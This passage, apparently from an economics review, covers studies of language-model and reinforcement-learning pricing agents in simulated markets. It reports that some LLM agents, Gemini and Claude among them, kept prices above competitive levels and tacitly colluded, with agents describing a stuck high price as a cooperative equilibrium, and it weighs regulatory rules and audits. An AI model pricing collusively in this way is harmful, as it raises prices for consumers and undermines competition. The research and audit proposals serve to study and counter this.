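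| Model | Average opening price | Periods with a price change, up to period 30 | Periods with a price change, after period 30 | Profit gain when all four firms use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.50 | 27% | 3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 50% | 8% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 77% | 27% | 0.24 |
| GPT | 1.87 | 40% | 23% | −0.15 |

Before seeing any sales, every Claude firm set its price at 2.50 and every Gemini firm at 3.00. They then lowered their prices and mostly stopped experimenting after about 30 periods. The price at which they stopped largely determined the outcome.

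In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini firms, the firms' prices stayed stuck at 3.00. Each firm earned about 0.034 per period, less than half the competitive profit of 0.081. Under the demand formula, if one firm had cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00, it would have earned 0.54, about 16 times as much. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. It is an extreme case of too little exploration, and the software has no exploration setting to adjust.

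Firms that changed their prices often did not always compete. GPT firms kept changing their prices but mostly tried to stay close to their rivals, and their plans contained no profit calculations. When all four firms used GPT, the average price drifted to 2.62, which is above the monopoly price, and this is why their profit gain was negative. DeepSeek firms undercut one another more deliberately, and half of their runs ended near the one-shot price.

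Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Models in the market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 |
| One of each | 0.02 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 |
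| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 |

Lee attributes the high profits in the first two markets to Gemini opening at a high price and stopping its price cuts early. But Gemini earned less than its partner in both. In the market with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79, and their profit gains were 0.59 and 0.87. After period 30, Gemini lowered its price in the period following a new undercut only 22 percent of the time, and Claude only 18 percent. Punishment therefore seems to have played a small part once prices had settled. But Lee did not force any price cuts, and the agents might have responded more strongly to larger ones.

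How a firm uses a model also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* compares two set-ups in a market with identical products. In the first, the model receives every past price, including its rival's, and sets a new price each period. Two such agents kept prices high. In the second, the model receives a summary of its own results every 25 periods and assigns probabilities to 21 prices, and the software uses those probabilities to draw prices. Two of these agents ended near the competitive price.

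In the second set-up, the model's behaviour came close to an exploration rule. It mostly repeated its previous probabilities, favoured prices that had recently been profitable and tested only a few prices above its current range. Its average price moved by a full step in only 22 percent of updates. Over 2,000 periods, it earned more than 70 percent of the two firms' combined profit against each of four learning algorithms, including Exp3 and UCB, mainly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. A firm that explores at random may therefore lose profit to a rival that uses a language model.

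Language-model sellers experiment very little, which may be a weakness when the market changes. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tested them alongside Thompson sampling and another bandit algorithm, and changed buyers' preferences partway through. The language models often failed to adjust their prices enough afterwards.

### Rules on exploration settings

Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm adopting pricing software on its own would not violate competition statutes in most jurisdictions, even if the software learned to collude. Some economists have therefore proposed that authorities regulate the pricing rules themselves, which they can inspect in the code.

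A rule could set a minimum rate of exploration or forbid schedules that end it too early. Asker and colleagues' results support such a rule, since more random exploration roughly halved prices in their simulated market. So does Abada and colleagues' finding that algorithms can get stuck at high prices when exploration fades quickly. When firms in Conjeaud's model choose their own exploration rates, they choose rates that keep profits above the competitive level.

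But longer exploration can also teach algorithms to punish. In the simulations by Den Boer and colleagues, slowing the decay of exploration raised the share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium from 1 percent to 55 percent. A rule that prevented spurious collusion could therefore produce more genuine collusion. Very heavy exploration would disrupt punishment, but it would also force firms to charge many prices that make no commercial sense.

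Requiring firms to run small, independent and permanent price experiments is better supported, at least for firms that estimate demand. In Wu and Zeevi's model, such experiments led to competitive prices even when firms ignored their rivals, at a small cost in profit. There is no comparable result for algorithms with memory, and Meylahn and Schäfer found that such algorithms can keep cooperating while exploring at a constant, moderate rate.

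Abada and Lambin's proposal to intervene while algorithms are still learning does not require setting a rate, but a regulator would have to know when that is. Neither approach is easy to apply to language models, for which the nearest equivalent is the wording of the prompt. Garra found that adding a regulatory warning to the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Charging the agents expected damages for high prices worked better, as did adding a competitor that priced at random.

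### More information for algorithms

A rule could instead give algorithms more feedback about the prices they did not charge. Synchronous updating led to competition in the simulations by Asker and colleagues, and telling bidders the lowest winning bid removed most of the collusion in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, markets became competitive within 10,000 periods when both sellers used rival prices to evaluate every possible price. When neither seller did, markets took a median of 600,000 periods, and some took several million.

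The same information can help algorithms with memory collude, because it lets them detect price cuts. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes in real time. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol and to address concerns about tacit collusion, but Clark and Ershov point out that it also gave algorithms training data and a perfect view of rivals' prices. When language models set prices, the two individual changes that lowered prices most were hiding the rival's price and replacing detailed histories with summaries.

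Hiding rivals' prices from all algorithms would not be safe either. The Q-learning algorithms of Eschenbaum and colleagues kept prices high with new rivals precisely when they could see only their own last price, and in Light and Wang's model, firms that leave out rivals' prices misjudge demand. A regulator would need to know what kind of algorithm receives the data. There is a clearer case for giving an algorithm information about the profits its seller missed than for giving it a detailed record of what each rival charged, although one can often be worked out from the other.

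### Audits of algorithms and pricing data

Clark and Ershov suggest testing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flagging those that respond to price cuts in a way that keeps prices high. This would be the forced-deviation test, run by a regulator. One difficulty, shown by the rematching results, is that an algorithm that punishes its training partner may compete with the rivals it meets in the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* also shows that the same language model can keep prices high or compete depending on its set-up, so auditors would have to test the whole system rather than the language model alone.

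The test can also give the wrong impression of why prices are high. In 92 percent of the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained, cutting the price for one period was unprofitable, as Calvano and colleagues had found. They then held each rival's strategy fixed and calculated the most profitable deviation, which could involve a series of prices. This deviation raised profit by 17.5 percent on average, and in all but one of the 1,024 pairs at least one firm could have gained. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices last because the algorithms never try these strategies.

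That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 0.2 percent loss that Calvano and colleagues reported. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the earlier figure as a one-step loss, which could explain part of the gap. They also trained their algorithms differently, for a fixed 2 million periods with a restart every 10,000. But Calvano and colleagues found that both firms played best replies in about half of their sessions, and a different measure of losses would not explain why almost no pair did so in the later study. If the larger figure also holds for the original algorithms, the case that they had learned genuine collusion is considerably weaker than it seemed.

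An auditor without access to the code could instead use a seller's records to check whether other prices would have earned more against the prices its rivals actually charged. In the standard market, a firm charging 1.78 against a rival also charging 1.78 could have earned about 10 percent more that period by charging 1.61, whereas a firm at the one-shot price could not have earned more. The check would flag high prices caused by either punishment or poor learning, but it could not show which was the cause.

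The audit would also depend on the seller's experiments. To estimate what a lower price would have earned, the auditor needs to know how sales respond to price, and a seller that has charged 1.78 for months has no recent data on this. If rivals changed their prices at the same times as the seller, an auditor who ignored rivals' prices would underestimate the gain from a price cut, just as the sellers' own algorithms do.
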